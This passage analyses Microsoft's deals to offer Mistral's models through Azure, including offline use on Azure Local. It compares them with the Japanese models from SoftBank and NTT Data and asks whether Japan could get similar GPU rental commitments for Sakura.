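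Microsoft now also offers Mistral's AI models in Foundry and Copilot Studio, and customers can run them on Azure Local, even without an outside connection. Microsoft's Japanese announcement included nothing comparable for SoftBank's Sarashina models. NTT Data added its tsuzumi model to Azure's catalog in 2024, and a larger effort to sell Japanese models through Azure could give their developers customers abroad.

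Brad Smith said the European deal provided "continuous and assured access" by combining American and European technology. That claim is most plausible for a customer that runs Mistral's models on its own disconnected machines. A customer that reaches Mistral's GPUs through Azure still needs Microsoft's software, as a customer in Japan would. Microsoft and Nvidia are also investors in Mistral, so the company is not entirely independent of its American suppliers.

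Japan could reasonably ask Microsoft for similar terms, starting with a commitment to rent a minimum number of Sakura's GPUs for several years. That would give Sakura steady income and reduce the risk to Japanese taxpayers. Sakura would still need enough customers of its own to survive if Microsoft did not renew the contract.
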